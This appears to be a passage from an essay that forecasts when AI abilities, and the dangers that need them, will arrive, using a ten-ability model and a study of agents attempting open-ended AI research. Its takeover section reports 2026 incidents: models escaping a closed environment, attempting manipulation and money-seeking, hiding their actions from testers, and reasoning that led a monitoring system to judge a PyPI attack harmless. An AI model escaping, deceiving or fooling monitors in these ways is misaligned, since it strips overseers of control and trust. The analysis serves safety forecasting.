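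The result also depends on AI research being one ability. Suppose it consists of two abilities, with engineering starting at 80 and judgement about what to investigate starting at 20. If the speed-up requires both, it begins only in year 8, and the last ability arrives after 8.3 years instead of nine. If engineering alone makes everything grow 1.5 times as fast, and both together make it grow three times as fast, judgement arrives in year 6 and the last ability after 6.3 years.

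In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found a split of this kind. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing power to write its own paper. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agent's papers as conference reviewers would.

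The agents did all the engineering without help, but both papers failed clearly, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed directions much like the original authors' directions, then ruled them out using small or artificial data sets. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course after that. When AI reviewers pointed out flaws in the research, the agents mostly added caveats to their existing findings. Both spent less than half of their budget for model use.

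Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures. The sample is still tiny, and the graders, who had already answered the questions in their own way, knew that an AI had written the papers. Newer models may also do better, and Anthropic relied on that expectation when it decided in November that it had met its threshold for AI research.

Research may not need full automation to speed up. If agents do the engineering and people supply the judgement, a research team could run many more experiments in a year. In the ten-ability model, this is another case where a person supplies the ability the system is worst at.

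### What a takeover would require

An AI takeover is the usual example of a harm that needs many abilities together. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom lists six that would matter: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and making money. In Aguirre's account, a takeover requires autonomy, generality and intelligence at once.

If a takeover needed six random abilities in the ten-ability model, it would become possible after 8.4 years on average. It could not happen before the average across the ten abilities reached 100, because only five of them would have reached 100 at that point. A ladder would therefore give some warning of a takeover, but it might give none of a harm that needs only one skill.

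This is less reassuring if one of the six skills can produce the others. Bostrom thought that a system able to improve its own intelligence could acquire the rest. A takeover would then follow soon after that ability appeared, as in *AI 2027*.

The incidents of 2026 involved early forms of several of these abilities, though in different models and on different occasions. OpenAI's models escaped from a closed environment. Mythos 5 tried to manipulate people and to find money, and in AISI's test it hid what it had done. In a later trial, its reasoning led one of Anthropic's monitoring systems to classify the PyPI attack as simulated and harmless.

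The models tried and failed to find money and to win over the maintainer, and both abilities would matter in a takeover. They were also trying to finish the exercise they had been given. Anthropic found no sign that the models in its four incidents had goals beyond the assigned task or that agents coordinated with each other. AISI did see agents use each other's work, but only to solve the same challenge.

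People disagree about whether single abilities such as escape are useful warning signs. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, treats escape and self-reproduction as relevant to safety. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan replies that people should assume every model will be capable of both. If every model could escape, testing for escape couldn't distinguish a safe model from a dangerous one. A takeover would still require the other abilities, so Narayanan's assumption is a reason to test for those instead.

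### The case that the distinction changes little

Someone could accept the arithmetic and still think that separate dates make little practical difference, because broad training improves most skills at once. This is why one factor explains so much of the variation in models' scores. Growth rates also look similar across subjects. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that AISI estimated in February that the length of hacking tasks models can finish was doubling every 4.7 months. METR's figure for software tasks was about 4.2 months.

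People and tools can fill the remaining gaps, as in the three-step example. If AI research then improves enough to speed up everything else, any gaps still left should close quickly. Coey sees no strong reason to expect scientific judgement to be an exception. Evolution probably shaped it in people, as it shaped face recognition and language, and AI has steadily matched or passed people at such skills. If this is right, most dangers will arrive within a short period, and one date will be enough for all of them.

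Similar growth rates don't close a gap, however. All ten abilities in the model grow at the same rate, and the last still reaches 100 nine years after the first. If two skills both double every 4.5 months and one starts at a quarter of the other's level, the weaker skill stays nine months behind. If it starts at a fortieth, as computer use did in METR's 2025 estimates, it stays two years behind. Two years could be long enough for a legislature to pass a law, though nine months may not be.

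The argument that people can fill an AI's gaps is also an argument against the ladder. If criminals can hire or learn whatever the AI lacks, when a harm occurs depends on the skills they can't easily get elsewhere, which is a reason to track those skills rather than the average.

Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University, forecasts the opposite in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, arguing that AI's abilities will remain extremely uneven. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between tasks whose results are easy to check and open-ended ones. An agent can improve by trial and error when a program scores each attempt, but no program can measure whether a research question was worth asking. Most tests of automated AI research use tasks with a checkable result, so they could make automated research seem closer than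 it is.

The chasm can divide tasks that the usual lists put under a single ability. Fixing a bug and deciding what software to build both count as software engineering, but only the first has an obvious test. The chasm would also affect some harms more than others. An attacker knows at once whether a break-in has worked, so a model can practise on thousands of simulated networks. Nobody can rehearse a takeover in the same way, and many of its steps would have no clear measure of success. If Kapoor and colleagues are right, break-ins by AI should become a danger long before a takeover does.

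Their evidence doesn't fully support their claim of a chasm. It comes largely from the test with two papers, which all three co-wrote with Kirgis. One test can show that a gap existed in the summer of 2026, but not that it was growing. They plan to repeat such tests regularly, and a few more rounds would show whether the gap lasts.

Kapoor and colleagues also expect the pace of social change to depend more on people and organisations than on what AI can do. Even if AI discovers drugs faster, clinical trials still take years. This argument works better for benefits than for harms, since hackers, unlike drug companies, don't need a regulator's approval. Organisations can also be slow to defend themselves, for example by taking months to install a security update.

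Some precautions make sense under either forecast. Kapoor et al. (2025), in *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, support independent audits, openness from developers and not letting AI control critical systems on its own. These precautions don't require knowing which ability will arrive next, but testing does, because testers with limited time have to decide which skills to check first.

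Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call society's resilience to AI risks the most neglected defence. In the ten-ability model, better defences would raise the level at which an ability becomes harmful. Raising that level from 100 to 120 would delay every danger by two years, however many abilities the danger required. If AI research had already tripled the abilities' rate of growth, the delay would be only eight months.
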